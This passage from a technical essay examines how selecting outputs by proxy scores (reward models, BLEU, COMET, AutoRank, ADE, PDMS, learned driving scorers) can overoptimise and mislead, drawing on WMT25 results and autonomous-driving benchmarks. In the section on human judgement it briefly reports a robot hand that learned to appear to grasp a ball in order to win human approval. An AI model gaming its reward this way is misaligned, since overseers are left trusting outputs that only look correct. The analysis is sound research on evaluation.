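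The losses were clearer on a second benchmark, which checks whether an image shows the right colours, shapes and arrangement of objects. With about 64 candidates, selecting for visual appeal lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58 and the score for complex scenes from 0.36 to 0.35. Selecting with ImageReward improved all six scores, raising texture to 0.74. It also did better on all six than selecting by the scorers' average rank, probably because the average included a scorer that ignores the prompt.

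Ma and colleagues also tried two searches that refine promising noise samples in small steps instead of drawing new ones. With the same amount of computation, these raised the score used for selection slightly less than independent draws did. Gemini also graded their outputs lower, so refinement showed no gain in quality in these tests.

Selection can also harm properties of the whole set of outputs, such as its variety. In another experiment, the team generated images of given object classes and kept those that a classifier recognised most confidently. As it searched more candidates, the selected images became less varied, because the most recognisable pictures of a class tend to look alike. The set can therefore become less representative of the range of real photographs, even if each choice is sensible on its own.

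### Overoptimising pointwise error and human judgement

Unlike a learned score, pointwise error against a known target is an exact measure of distance, so the selected candidate is always the closest one, and searching more candidates keeps bringing the output closer to the target. If the target is good, a very large pool is fairly safe. In the two-path example, the selector could choose the colliding path from a small pool, but a large pool will almost certainly contain a path close to the recorded driver's. If the target is wrong or noisy, a wider search reproduces its faults more closely.

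An estimate of pointwise error has no such safe limit. Minimum Bayes risk selection with squared distance picks the candidate nearest the pool's average. Suppose 1% of a model's paths hit an obstacle at 0 and the rest pass it at −2 or +2 equally often. With 100 candidates, the pool contains a colliding path 63% of the time, and the selector nearly always picks it because the average is close to 0. Learned verifiers can also get worse as the pool grows, as V-GPS did beyond eight candidates in the RoboMonkey study.

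Average error over a test set can also make the selected model look better than it is. Gao and colleagues describe ordinary overfitting as a special case of the same problem, in which the proxy is performance on a limited sample. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and chance independently shifts each one's measured error by a typical 0.01. The lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 0.019 below the true error, so reporting it will overstate the model's accuracy.

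Human ratings also contain random error, so a winning candidate's average rating is usually too high when it is calculated from the same votes that selected it. Systematic errors in human ratings are more serious. Gao and colleagues distinguish the gap between a reward model and its labels, which they measured, from the gap between the labels and what people want, which they could not measure with their gold model. They mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A reward model that predicted those human judgements perfectly would also have rewarded this behaviour.

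People rarely judge hundreds of candidates for one input, which limits how far a search can rely directly on their judgement. Training a model on clicks or on a reward model removes that limit, as may have happened with the GPT-4o update. But a wrong output can win even in a modest pool. If one output in a hundred is wrong but more convincing than any correct one, 15% of pools of 16 will contain such an output. Asking a second group of raters to confirm the winner would correct for outputs that won by luck, but raters who share the first group's weakness would choose the same wrong output again.

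## Text ranked by reference overlap, learned metrics and people

Texts can't be compared by subtracting pixels or time steps, so distance from a target has to be defined another way. The oldest automatic scores for text count the words or letter sequences that a candidate shares with a *reference*, a text that a person wrote for the same input, and more overlap counts as less distance.

### Counting shared words and letters

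BLEU, which dates from 2002, is the classic score for translation. Let $p_n$ be the share of the candidate's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. BLEU combines the shares for one to four words and reduces the score of candidates that are too short:

$$\text{BLEU}=\min\!\big(1,\,e^{\,1-r/c}\big)\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $r$ is the length of the reference and $c$ that of the candidate. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, started from the opposite question, how much of the reference the candidate covers. Many reports now combine coverage and precision in one figure. chrF compares sequences of one to six letters instead of words, which suits languages whose words change their endings. A variant called chrF++ adds single words and word pairs.

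Some shifts that ruin a pixel-by-pixel comparison barely affect these scores. An extra word at the start of a sentence moves every later word by one place but leaves nearly all the shared phrases intact. However, the scores cannot detect the same meaning in different words. Suppose the reference is "The council did not approve the new budget on Monday".

| Candidate | BLEU | ROUGE (single words) | chrF |
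|---|---|---|---|
| The council did approve the new budget on Monday | **67** | **95** | **88** |
| On Monday, councillors rejected the proposed budget | 0 | 47 | 41 |

The scores run from 0 to 100 and ignore capitals and punctuation. The first candidate reverses the meaning by dropping one word, yet it scores far higher than the correct paraphrase on all three metrics. The paraphrase gets a BLEU of zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Software usually adds a small constant to avoid such zeros, but this would not change the order. A second reference containing "rejected" would match more of the paraphrase, but no practical number of references covers all the good ways to write a sentence.

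### Metrics trained on human ratings

Learned metrics replace the counting rule with a model that predicts the rating a person would give. COMET, one of the best known, uses a multilingual language model to turn the source text, the candidate and the reference into vectors. A small network then computes a score from these vectors and their differences and products. It is trained to minimise the squared difference between its scores and the ratings people gave to earlier machine translations.

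MetricX is a larger language model from Google that takes the texts together as input and predicts an error score from 0 to 25, where lower is better. Google trained it first on plain quality ratings and then on scores based on errors marked by experts. In the budget example, such a model can learn that "rejected" is close to "did not approve" and that a missing "not" is a serious error.

Some learned metrics need no reference. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, scores a translation using only the source text, a task called *quality estimation*. It is effectively a reward model, and a system can use it to select outputs at run time. A system can also use a reference-based metric at run time by treating the other candidates as references, as in minimum Bayes risk selection.

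Kocmi and colleagues tested whether CometKiwi gives high scores to untranslated text. A full human translation scored 0.55 and a plain copy of the source scored 0.23. The first half of the source joined to the second half of the translation scored 0.38, about the same as half a translation on its own. CometKiwi therefore does penalize untranslated text. But it has no input that specifies the target language, so a fluent translation into the wrong language can still score well.

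### Summaries selected by ROUGE and by reward models

In an early experiment, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI compared overlap, learned scores and human judgement on summaries of Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). They trained reward models on people's choices between summaries. They then generated many summaries of each post with a model trained on human-written ones, kept the summary that scored highest on a given metric, and asked people to judge the selected summaries. They repeated this with different numbers of summaries per post, using ROUGE as the overlap metric and several reward models, including an early one trained on about three-quarters as much data.

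Human preference for summaries selected by ROUGE peaked with a small pool of candidates and at a low level. For all the reward models, it peaked with a larger pool and at a substantially higher level. Selection by reward models therefore kept improving with more candidates after selection by ROUGE had stopped, until the models' own errors outweighed the benefit.

ROUGE also became less accurate at predicting labellers' preferences as the summaries improved. It matched their preferences about 57% of the time when they compared summaries from models trained only on human-written examples, but only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on summaries from a model trained with human feedback. PSNR may likewise become less accurate as image restoration improves.

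The reward models did well on errors that overlap metrics miss. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of people in reference summaries, which changes who did what but keeps nearly every word. The larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the original higher 97% of the time. It did worse when labellers had improved a summary with an edit that also shortened it. The model scored the edited version higher 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

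All these models are several generations old, so the pool sizes at which the curves peaked are a poor guide to current systems. The difference between the curves is more likely to last, because ROUGE isn't trained and so can't improve with better data.

### Translations selected by one metric or several

In the Reddit experiment, people checked a learned score. Translation researchers often checked outputs selected with one learned metric by scoring them with another, which is much cheaper than paying people to judge them. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested whether that check works.

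They drew 128 translations of each source text from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and used each of many metrics to select one. For metrics that need a reference, they used minimum Bayes risk selection. The baseline was *greedy decoding*, in which the model picks the most likely next word at each step to produce a single translation. Experts then marked the errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs.

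Selecting by one metric necessarily raised that metric's score, and it also raised the scores of related metrics, but the experts did not find the selected translations better than the greedy ones. A team that selected with MetricX and checked the result with COMET would have reported an improvement that the experts did not find. Learned metrics make similar mistakes, probably because they are trained on much the same ratings and start from similar language models, so a translation that scores too high on one tends to score too high on the others.

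The paper notes that selection with learned metrics beat greedy decoding in earlier work, so it does not always fail. A strong generator may leave less room for improvement, because its greedy translation is already good and the remaining differences are about as large as the metrics' errors.

Combining metrics beat greedy decoding in the experts' ratings. The successful selectors kept the candidate with the best average rank under several metrics. Suppose one candidate ranks 1st, 40th and 61st under three metrics, and another ranks 5th, 8th and 11th. Using only the first metric would select the first candidate, but averaging selects the second, whose average rank is 8 rather than 34. Ranks also make metrics comparable when one runs from 0 to 25 and another from 0 to 1. However, they discard the size of the differences between scores, so a disastrous translation can rank directly below one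 that is only slightly weaker than the best.

How much an average helps depends on how far the metrics' errors coincide. If $k$ metrics have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}.$$

Averaging five metrics with independent errors cuts the error variance to 20% of a single metric's, but only to 60% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding a sixth metric that resembles the first five helps little, while a weaker metric that makes different errors may help more.

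### The automatic ranking at WMT25

The 2025 edition of WMT, a yearly translation contest, provides a larger and more recent comparison. Its organisers evaluated 60 systems, and 11 of the participating teams reported using minimum Bayes risk selection. There were too many systems for people to judge them all, so the organisers first ranked them automatically and sent about 18 per language pair to human annotators.

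In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned participants that the ranking might favour systems that rerank their own outputs. They tried to limit this bias by averaging five scores for most language pairs. MetricX and XCOMET compared each translation with a reference, while CometKiwi and two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, judged it without one.

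To compute AutoRank, the organisers took each system's distance from the median system on each metric and divided it by the gap between the best system and the 25th percentile. This kept a few terrible systems from compressing the differences among the others. They then averaged the results across metrics and rescaled them so that the best system scores 1 and the worst system's score equals the number of systems.

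Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with seven billion parameters, came first on AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later evaluated. In the human ranking, it had the highest average of any machine system in only one of those 15 pairs, English–Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs.

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the difference arose in training. Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained by reinforcement learning on scores from a larger version of XCOMET and from a language-model judge that used the same prompting method as the two judges in AutoRank. If they are right, this is a case of training on a metric rather than using one to choose among finished candidates, but the scores would be inflated for the same reason. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best of the smaller, openly released systems in 10 language pairs.

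Here are some of the largest changes, with places counted among the 18 machine systems that people scored in each pair.

| Target language (from English) | System | Reported use of metrics or candidates | Automatic place | Human place | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | Wenyiil | Selection by several methods | 2 | joint 16 | 1.4 |
| Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Training reward | 1 | joint 12 | 3.2 |
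| Egyptian Arabic | Command A | None, prompted by organisers | 15 | 2 | 74.0 |
| Japanese | In2x | Minimum Bayes risk selection | 2 | 12 | 77.8 |
| Japanese | Mistral-Medium | None, prompted by organisers | 10 | 3 | 84.8 |
| Chinese | Claude 4 | None, prompted by organisers | 12 | 3 | 86.9 |
| Italian | Laniqo | Minimum Bayes risk selection and quality estimation | 10 | 18 | 53.4 |

With some exceptions, the systems that fell had used metrics to train or to select outputs, and those that rose were general language models that the organisers had asked for a translation. Algharb, for example, also selected its outputs with metrics but rose from fourth place to first in Chinese. The automatic ranking was still useful in most language pairs. In English–Czech, for instance, its rank correlation with the human ranking of the machine systems was about 0.80.

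Two systems in that pair show how the average can hide a disagreement. Laniqo selected its translations with metrics, while Claude 4 did not.

| English–Czech | Laniqo | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | **0.643** | 0.606 |
| XCOMET | **0.608** | 0.522 |
| MetricX (errors, lower is better) | **6.5** | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 69.9 | **83.0** |
| Command A as judge | 67.3 | **78.6** |
| AutoRank (lower is better) | **8.8** | 9.0 |
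| Human score | 66.1 | **79.6** |

All three trained metrics preferred Laniqo and both language-model judges preferred Claude 4, so the two systems were nearly equal on AutoRank. Human raters scored Claude 4 more than 13 points higher. The judges were closer to the human ratings, but they offer no lasting protection against systems trained to score well, because some teams had already used the same kind of judge as a reward.

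The metrics often disagreed on individual passages too. For each passage, the organisers divided the systems into ten bands under each metric. In 56% of cases, the metrics placed the same translation at least four bands apart, and in 24% at least six.

### One model before and after tuning

The organisers and a participating team each entered a version of Command A, a language model with 111 billion parameters. The organisers prompted the ordinary version. The team trained its version, CommandA-WMT, on preferences between translations and used minimum Bayes risk selection. People scored translations from both versions in eight language pairs.

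| Language pair | AutoRank, ordinary | AutoRank, tuned | Human score, ordinary | Human score, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | **82.6** |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | **86.3** |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | **88.7** |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | **75.5** |
| English–Korean | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | **−4.3** |
| English–Maasai | 7.9 | 6.4 | 1.3 | **1.5** |
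| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | **86.8** | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | **74.0** | 34.6 |

The Korean scores are error penalties, so values closer to zero are better. AutoRank improved in every pair. Human scores clearly improved in the first three, where the statistical ranges of the two versions' ranks do not overlap. The next three differences are too small to separate the versions, and the last two are real declines. Training and selection changed together, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of selection. It does suggest that such changes can produce real gains, but that developers can't use AutoRank to identify the languages in which those gains occur.

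### The wrong kind of Arabic

In Egyptian Arabic, the rank correlation between the automatic and human rankings was negative, at about −0.27. The top four systems in AutoRank all scored below 4 out of 100 with people. The human scores were reliable, since the three annotators' scores on a shared set of passages had a correlation of 0.96.

Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and official documents, instead of the Egyptian dialect the task required. A metric with no label for the target language gives a fluent translation into the standard variety a high score. CometKiwi gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.658 and the ordinary Command A 0.533, while people scored them 3.2 and 74.0 respectively.

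Kocmi and colleagues told the language-model judges which language to expect, hoping to prevent such mistakes, and this partly worked. GPT-4.1 gave its highest scores to Gemini 2.5 Pro and to its own translations. Like the human raters, it scored Command A above Shy-hunyuan-MT, but by only five points compared with their 71, and the three trained metrics outweighed this small gap in the average. The second judge ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above Command A.

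Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, gave the opposite result. The organisers did not trust the learned metrics there, so they used only chrF++, which measures letter and word overlap. Its rank correlation with human judgements was about 0.83, partly because the systems were easy to rank, with human scores ranging from 1.7 to 94.9. Teams also had less reason to optimise for chrF++ than for the learned metrics. In addition, a translation into a neighbouring language loses points on an overlap score because its words don't match the reference. In Maasai, where chrF++ was again the only metric, the correlation was only about 0.28, but no system produced usable translations.

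Reference overlap is harder to justify when the candidates are better than the reference. The WMT25 references came from professional agencies, yet they reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. In English–Chinese, ten machine systems scored above the human translation.

### Checking the human ranking

Human judgements decide the official ranking, but annotators were more consistent in some languages than in others. The correlation between annotators was only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, so small differences between systems in those languages deserve little weight. A fall as large as In2x's in Japanese is more reliable, because each system's score is the average of nearly 400 annotations.

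The English–Serbian annotations had a systematic fault. Serbian has two alphabets, and the task asked for Cyrillic. Some annotators marked every word of a Latin-script translation as an error without looking for actual mistakes, and lowered the score by anywhere from 10 to 90 points. They also missed some words that do not exist in Serbian.

A translation researcher therefore rescored nine versions of 40 passages. In the original annotations, marked errors covered 76.6% of the words in the translations by UvA-MT, a system that wrote almost entirely in the Latin script, compared with 14.7% in the second round. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Shy-hunyuan-MT and the human translation remained the top four, but their order changed, and GPT-4.1 dropped from first to fourth. Claude 4's score fell from 85.9 to 63.2, while Shy-hunyuan-MT's fell only from 86.4 to 85.8. The second round reflects one person's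 judgement on a small sample, so it is better evidence of mistakes in the original annotations than of the correct ranking.

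## Driving plans ranked by displacement error, learned scorers and raters

A driving plan is a list of positions, so its distance from a recorded drive is easy to compute. Software can also replay the scene and check whether the plan hits anything, a test that has no equivalent for summaries or translations. Researchers have scored the same plans in several ways.

| Score | What it checks | What it needs | Better |
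|---|---|---|---|
| Average displacement error (ADE) | Distance from the path the driver took | The recorded path | Lower |
| PDMS | Rules on collisions, road edges, progress and comfort | The later positions of other road users, and a map | Higher, from 0 to 100 |
| Rater Feedback Score (RFS) | Distance from three plans that people rated | The ratings | Higher, from 4 to 10 |
| Learned scorer | A prediction of how good the plan is | Sensor data and a trained model | Higher |

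Only the learned scorer can choose a plan on the road, because the others need information from afterwards.

### Average displacement error

ADE is the average distance between the planned and recorded positions at matching times:

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t-h_t\rVert,$$

where $p_t$ is the planned position and $h_t$ the recorded one. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, present a Waymo dataset of rare driving situations with four positions a second for five seconds, so $T$ is 20.

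Like action error in the robot tests, ADE does not depend on the direction of a miss. Suppose the recorded driver holds 12 metres per second (43 km/h) on a straight road. A plan that follows the same line at 11 metres per second falls one metre further behind every second and has an ADE of 2.6 m. A plan that keeps the driver's speed but runs one metre to the side has an ADE of 1.0 m, so ADE ranks it well ahead of the slightly slower plan even though it could hit a cyclist.

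ADE also treats one recorded path as the only right answer, which is why the colliding path looked good in the two-path example. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, searched for other good answers by smoothly bending recorded paths and simulating the results. They kept alternatives that scored at least 95 out of 100 on a rule-based test, passed further checks and differed from one another by at least 0.25 m on average. In 95,998 scenes they found 2.61 million such paths, about 27 per scene, with a limit of 32 per scene. Many of these are small variations on one manoeuvre, but ADE would rank them all below the recorded path.

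### The simulator score PDMS

That rule-based test was the *predictive driver model score* (PDMS), from a driving benchmark called NAVSIM. A simulator carries out the plan for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. It then computes

$$\text{PDMS}=100\times \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

Each component runs from 0 to 1. NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays in the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the time to collision stays above a minimum, and C measures comfort.

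Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, a zero on either makes the score zero. A smooth, fast plan that leaves the road therefore scores 0. A plan that stays safely in place gets nothing for progress and scores 58. A plan with 80% progress and no other deductions scores 92. An extended version, EPDMS, also multiplies by terms for driving direction and traffic lights, and adds lane keeping to the average.

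Unlike ADE, PDMS distinguishes collisions from harmless deviations, but only for annotated hazards. Xu and colleagues point out that annotating a flock of birds is impractical, and that the score heavily penalises a car for leaving the road even to avoid an emergency. Other road users also never react to the plan being scored. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, add that a safe plan can score highly even if it misses the turning it was supposed to take.

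### How Waymo's raters score three plans

The Waymo dataset contains 4,021 driving segments, chosen from situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. Raters first watch a segment and find the earliest frame that shows the critical event. A motion-prediction model supplies up to 64 plans from that moment. Software then sorts the plans by driving decision and selects a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The raters choose three from this set, including at least one they consider appropriate.

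Each plan starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, so a plan that reacts late and then hesitates gets 7. Raters can deduct more when several faults occur together. They see the map, the camera images and what the other road users did next, so they have much better information than the raters in the van scene had.

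Xu and colleagues treat a rating of 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible plan. But a plan whose only fault is a near miss would get 8 under the published deductions, so a fairly high rating does not rule out a safety problem.

### From three ratings to a score for any plan

A planner's output rarely coincides with one of the three rated plans, so RFS extends their ratings to nearby plans. It compares positions at three and five seconds. Let $s$ be the rating of one plan, $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ the sideways and lengthwise distances from it, and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ the tolerances. The score at that moment is

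$$s\times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\,0)},\qquad m=\max\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}},\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}}\right).$$

An output within both tolerances of a rated plan gets that plan's full rating. Outside them, the score is divided by ten for each additional distance equal to the tolerance. At each of two moments, RFS takes the best score across the three rated plans. It then averages the two scores and raises any result below 4 to 4.

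For a car moving at 11 metres per second or more, the tolerances at three seconds are 1.0 m sideways and 4.0 m lengthwise. An output that is 1.2 m to the side of a plan rated 10 therefore gets

$$10\times0.1^{\,1.2-1}=6.3.$$

At five seconds the tolerances grow to 1.8 m and 7.2 m. An output still 1.2 m to the side scores 10 there, and its RFS is about 8.2. Below walking pace the tolerances are half as wide, so the same miss would score 0.4 and 4.6, and the average of 2.5 would be raised to 4.

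RFS can give high scores to several different plans, which corrects the main fault of ADE. However, the raters never see the plan being scored. RFS calculates its score from the ratings of three other plans and its distance from them, so RFS is also partly a distance measure.

It therefore has some of the same weaknesses. Suppose raters gave 10 to the path of the driver travelling at 12 metres per second. The slightly slow plan also gets 10, which is sensible, but so does the plan that runs one metre to the side, even if a cyclist is there. A safe plan unlike any of the three rated ones gets 4, the same score as an exact copy of a plan that raters scored 1.

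Xu and colleagues checked RFS by training a simple planner on rare scenes, then adding camera views, then sampling several plans. The average RFS rose from 7.14 to 7.39. This shows that RFS responds to changes that should help, but the check did not compare RFS with fresh human ratings of the same outputs.

### Nineteen planners on two scores

Xu and colleagues plotted ADE against RFS for 19 planners submitted to Waymo's leaderboard and found only a mild tendency for planners with better ADE to have better RFS. WayNet had an ADE of 2.8 m, among the best, but a much lower RFS than most. HMVLM had a worse ADE than many submissions but an RFS near the top.

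This is good evidence that the two scores can rank planners differently. It doesn't show which ranking is closer to safe driving, because the comparison had no third measure. The comparison also used averages over a test set, so it provides little evidence of how often the scores would disagree about candidates for one scene.

Three of the planners used language models from the same family and wrote out their reasoning before giving a plan. They differed in whether and how they used reinforcement learning.

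| Planner | Reward in reinforcement learning | Driving datasets used in training | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | ADE | Waymo, nuPlan, nuScenes | 7.556 |
| HMVLM | None | Waymo | 7.736 |
| Poutine | RFS | Waymo, CoVLA | **7.986** |

Xu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning helped both AutoVLA and Poutine, but Poutine more. They attribute the difference mainly to the reward. That is plausible, but the planners also learned from different datasets and styles of written reasoning. HMVLM beat AutoVLA without any reinforcement learning, so those other differences must matter too.

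The test also favoured Poutine, because the leaderboard used the same score that Poutine was trained on. The translation systems trained on automatic metrics had the same advantage until people scored their output. A fairer test would be to train one planner twice, changing only the reward, and have people judge the resulting plans.

### New hazards in plans with good scores

In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) supplied a third measure. In their procedure, FluidTest, annotators judge whether a plan adds a hazard that the recorded driver's path did not have. Language-model agents then sort the hazards into 32 types based on California's driver handbook, and human reviewers settle cases the agents leave unresolved.

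The team applied it to three planners in 151 scenes from the Waymo validation set. They left out scenes with an obviously uncertain future, a driver who kept a constant speed, or serious camera errors.

| Planner | ADE over five seconds (m) | Plans that added any hazard | Plans that added a collision hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | **2.44** | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 | **51%** | **9%** |

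The planner with the lowest ADE added hazards most often. RFS was not a reliable guide to hazards either. When Sun and colleagues divided plans into ten groups by RFS, 40% of the plans in the top group added a hazard.

Three plans with a perfect RFS of 10 show how this can happen. In one scene, the recorded driver yielded to a cyclist, but the planner's output and the plan that raters had scored 10 both failed to yield. In another, the driver stayed still while both plans crept into a junction. Here the raters had approved the behaviour that FluidTest counts as hazardous. In the third scene, the top-rated plan turned left properly, while the planner's output headed for the edge of the road and still scored 10. The scoring error came from the distance formula, which can fail on sharp turns.

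ADE was more useful for comparing one planner's outputs than for comparing different planners. Plans with larger errors added hazards more often, especially when the error was measured over five seconds instead of three, because many mistakes appear only once the car has committed to a turn or a lane. RFS tracked hazards less well than ADE.

That last comparison is slightly uneven because FluidTest and ADE both use the recorded path as their reference, and RFS does not. A plan that copies the recorded path exactly has zero error and, by definition, no added hazard, while a different manoeuvre can still score well on RFS.

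### How far to trust the FluidTest result

The reversal between ADE and hazards rests on small differences in ADE. Poutine and VMA differ by only 2 cm, and the full range across models is 18 cm. The result therefore shows that a slight lead in ADE is a poor guide to safety, but not that large errors are harmless. The hazard rates are also uncertain, since VMA and RAP differ by only about three scenes out of 151. The gap between Poutine and RAP, about 21 scenes, is harder to attribute to chance.

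The version of Poutine was also a reimplementation, because its developers had not released code or a trained model. The reimplementation's RFS and ADE were similar to those of the original base model, but its hazards might differ. VMA is the team's own planner.

The hazard measure has its own bias towards caution. Annotators had to count any plausible future risk, and the 32 hazard types include low-quality driving as well as danger, so Poutine's 65% is not a crash rate. The collision column is closer to what most people would call unsafe, and Poutine and VMA are practically level on it.

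Three researchers from the project gave matching labels in 79% of cases, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.71. Two annotators from outside the project agreed less. Sun and colleagues say these two had trouble reconstructing the motion from paths drawn on camera images. Two of the researchers had produced noisier labels until the team added examples to the instructions. The outside annotators did not receive the same training, so it is unclear whether other trained annotators would reach the same hazard rates.

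Sun and colleagues also argue that a good measure should find the same scenes difficult for different planners. The worst 10% of scenes for Poutine and for RAP overlapped by 56% under ADE and by 25% under RFS, while the scenes with added hazards overlapped by 73%. But hazards occurred in more than half of the scenes for both planners, so about 65% of RAP's hazardous scenes would be hazardous for Poutine by chance. Two unrelated sets of 10% would share a tenth of their scenes. The higher overlap is therefore weak evidence that the hazard measure is better.

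### Learned scorers choosing from a fixed set

Many planners now propose several plans and use a learned scorer to choose one. The scorer uses only the car's sensor data to predict the result a simulator would compute if it were given the next few seconds. Most scorers are trained on simulator results, so they are reward models whose labels come from rules instead of people.

Learning to score plans is difficult partly because a tiny change in a plan can reverse its label. A plan that just clears a kerb and one that clips it can be centimetres apart and receive opposite scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, note that a competent planner proposes few plans near such a boundary, so a scorer trained on its proposals has few informative examples to learn from.

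They created more plans by shifting the recorded path in small steps towards the edge of the road or the vehicle ahead until it broke a rule. Training on these plans raised EPDMS by 0.3 points with each of two planners. The same number of random variations raised it by almost nothing with one planner and by 0.1 points with the other, so where the examples were placed mattered more than how many there were.

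Chen and colleagues built a more general scorer, DriveReward, from a vision-language model with one billion parameters. It takes the front camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, the navigation instruction and one plan, and writes an assessment before giving its scores. Simulator rules supplied most of the training labels, and a larger language model judged whether each plan ran a red light or crossed a solid line.

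In all three tests below, the planner stayed the same and only the choice among its proposals changed.

| Scorer | Planner | Plans per scene | Without the scorer | Scorer's choice | Best available | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveReward | AdaThinkDrive | 4 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 93.0 | 7% |
| Li and colleagues | DiffusionDrive | 20 | 88.3 | 90.05 | 95.87 | 23% |
| Li and colleagues | MeanFuser | 8 | 89.5 | 90.41 | 94.33 | 19% |

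The DriveReward row uses PDMS and the others use EPDMS, so the shares are easier to compare than the scores. DriveReward improved the result by 0.22%, while oracle selection from the same four plans would have improved it by 3.0%, so the scorer missed most of the possible improvement.

DriveReward's small gain in total score also came with a loss of safety. Its choices raised the progress component from 84.4 to 87.1, but lowered collision avoidance from 98.4 to 98.0, staying on the road from 97.8 to 97.5 and time to collision from 95.2 to 94.1. The oracle's choices improved all four. A developer who cared most about collisions would have done better without DriveReward.

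The scorer by Li and colleagues did not have this problem. With DiffusionDrive, it improved both collision avoidance and staying on the road, but worsened lane keeping. It received the planner's representation of the scene, whereas DriveReward had only the front camera. That may have helped, but the two studies differ in too many ways to identify the reason.

A scorer that selects poorly can still be useful for training. Chen and colleagues trained a planner with DriveReward as the reward in Bench2Drive, a simulator in which the car's actions affect what happens next. The driving score rose from 40.2 to 51.4, compared with 55.0 when the reward came from the simulator's rules. Comfort fell sharply under both rewards, from 42.9 to 19.2 and 14.8.

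### Searching more plans with the same scorer

If the best plan in the pool is not good enough, a developer can search for more plans. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can make the selected plan worse. It took the top 64 proposals from each of six planners in 12,146 NAVSIM scenes and added 960 candidates per scene. A scorer from the planner DrivoR chose from both the original and the enlarged pools. The table gives the changes in PDMS points.

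| Planner | Plan the scorer selected | Best available plan | Advantage of two scorers over one in the larger pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | −1.89 | +0.22 | +2.18 |
| iPad | −1.88 | +0.36 | +2.34 |
| Hydra-MDP | −1.75 | +0.49 | +1.85 |
| GTRS | −1.50 | +0.50 | +1.45 |
| ZTRS | −1.49 | +1.47 | +1.77 |
| RAP-DINO | −1.49 | +0.45 | +2.25 |

For all six planners, the search found better plans, but the scorer selected worse ones. With ZTRS, regret grew by nearly three points. The theory of wider search predicts this pattern when a score has large errors on some bad candidates.

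However, the added candidates were a severe test of the DrivoR scorer. About 60% of them came from rounds of search that adjusted plans to raise that scorer's scores, and the same scorer then made the selection. Adding plans drawn at random from a planner would exploit the scorer's errors less and might do less harm. Selection is also difficult because a small change can make a good plan bad. In one scene, moving the requested endpoint sideways by 5 cm changed PDMS from 100 to 0.

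Adding a second scorer, from a planner called ChainFlow, roughly cancelled the loss. A new plan was accepted only if DrivoR scored it higher than the current one and ChainFlow scored it no lower. The wider search still brought little benefit, changing the result by between −0.17 and +0.36 points compared with using both scorers on the original 64 plans.

The complete DriveTTO method searches more cautiously. It starts from the planner's own proposals, makes local changes and keeps the current plan unless a replacement passes the method's checks. A version with only one scorer improved all six planners, so a wider search does not always make selection worse.

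Most of that improvement came from choosing better among the original plans. For ZTRS, PDMS rose from 87.13 to 90.56 when the DrivoR scorer reranked the top 64, and to 91.02 when the search was added. For the other four planners compared this way, the search added 0.19 to 0.55 points.

The full version, with two scorers, raised average PDMS over all scenes from 94.88 to 95.51 but lowered the score by more than 20 points in 118 scenes. The planner it started from scored zero in 198 scenes. The full version raised about 102 of these above zero but caused about 41 new zeros, leaving 137. Rao and colleagues used test scenes to choose some settings, so the gains need confirmation on other recordings. Encoding the scene and searching took a median of 1.31 seconds, and none of the tests imposed a real-time deadline.

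### Driver takeovers as a human signal

All these scorers rely on the simulator's criteria for good driving. Human ratings could broaden those criteria, but rating plans scene by scene is slow. Cars already in use provide another kind of human judgement whenever a driver takes over from the software.

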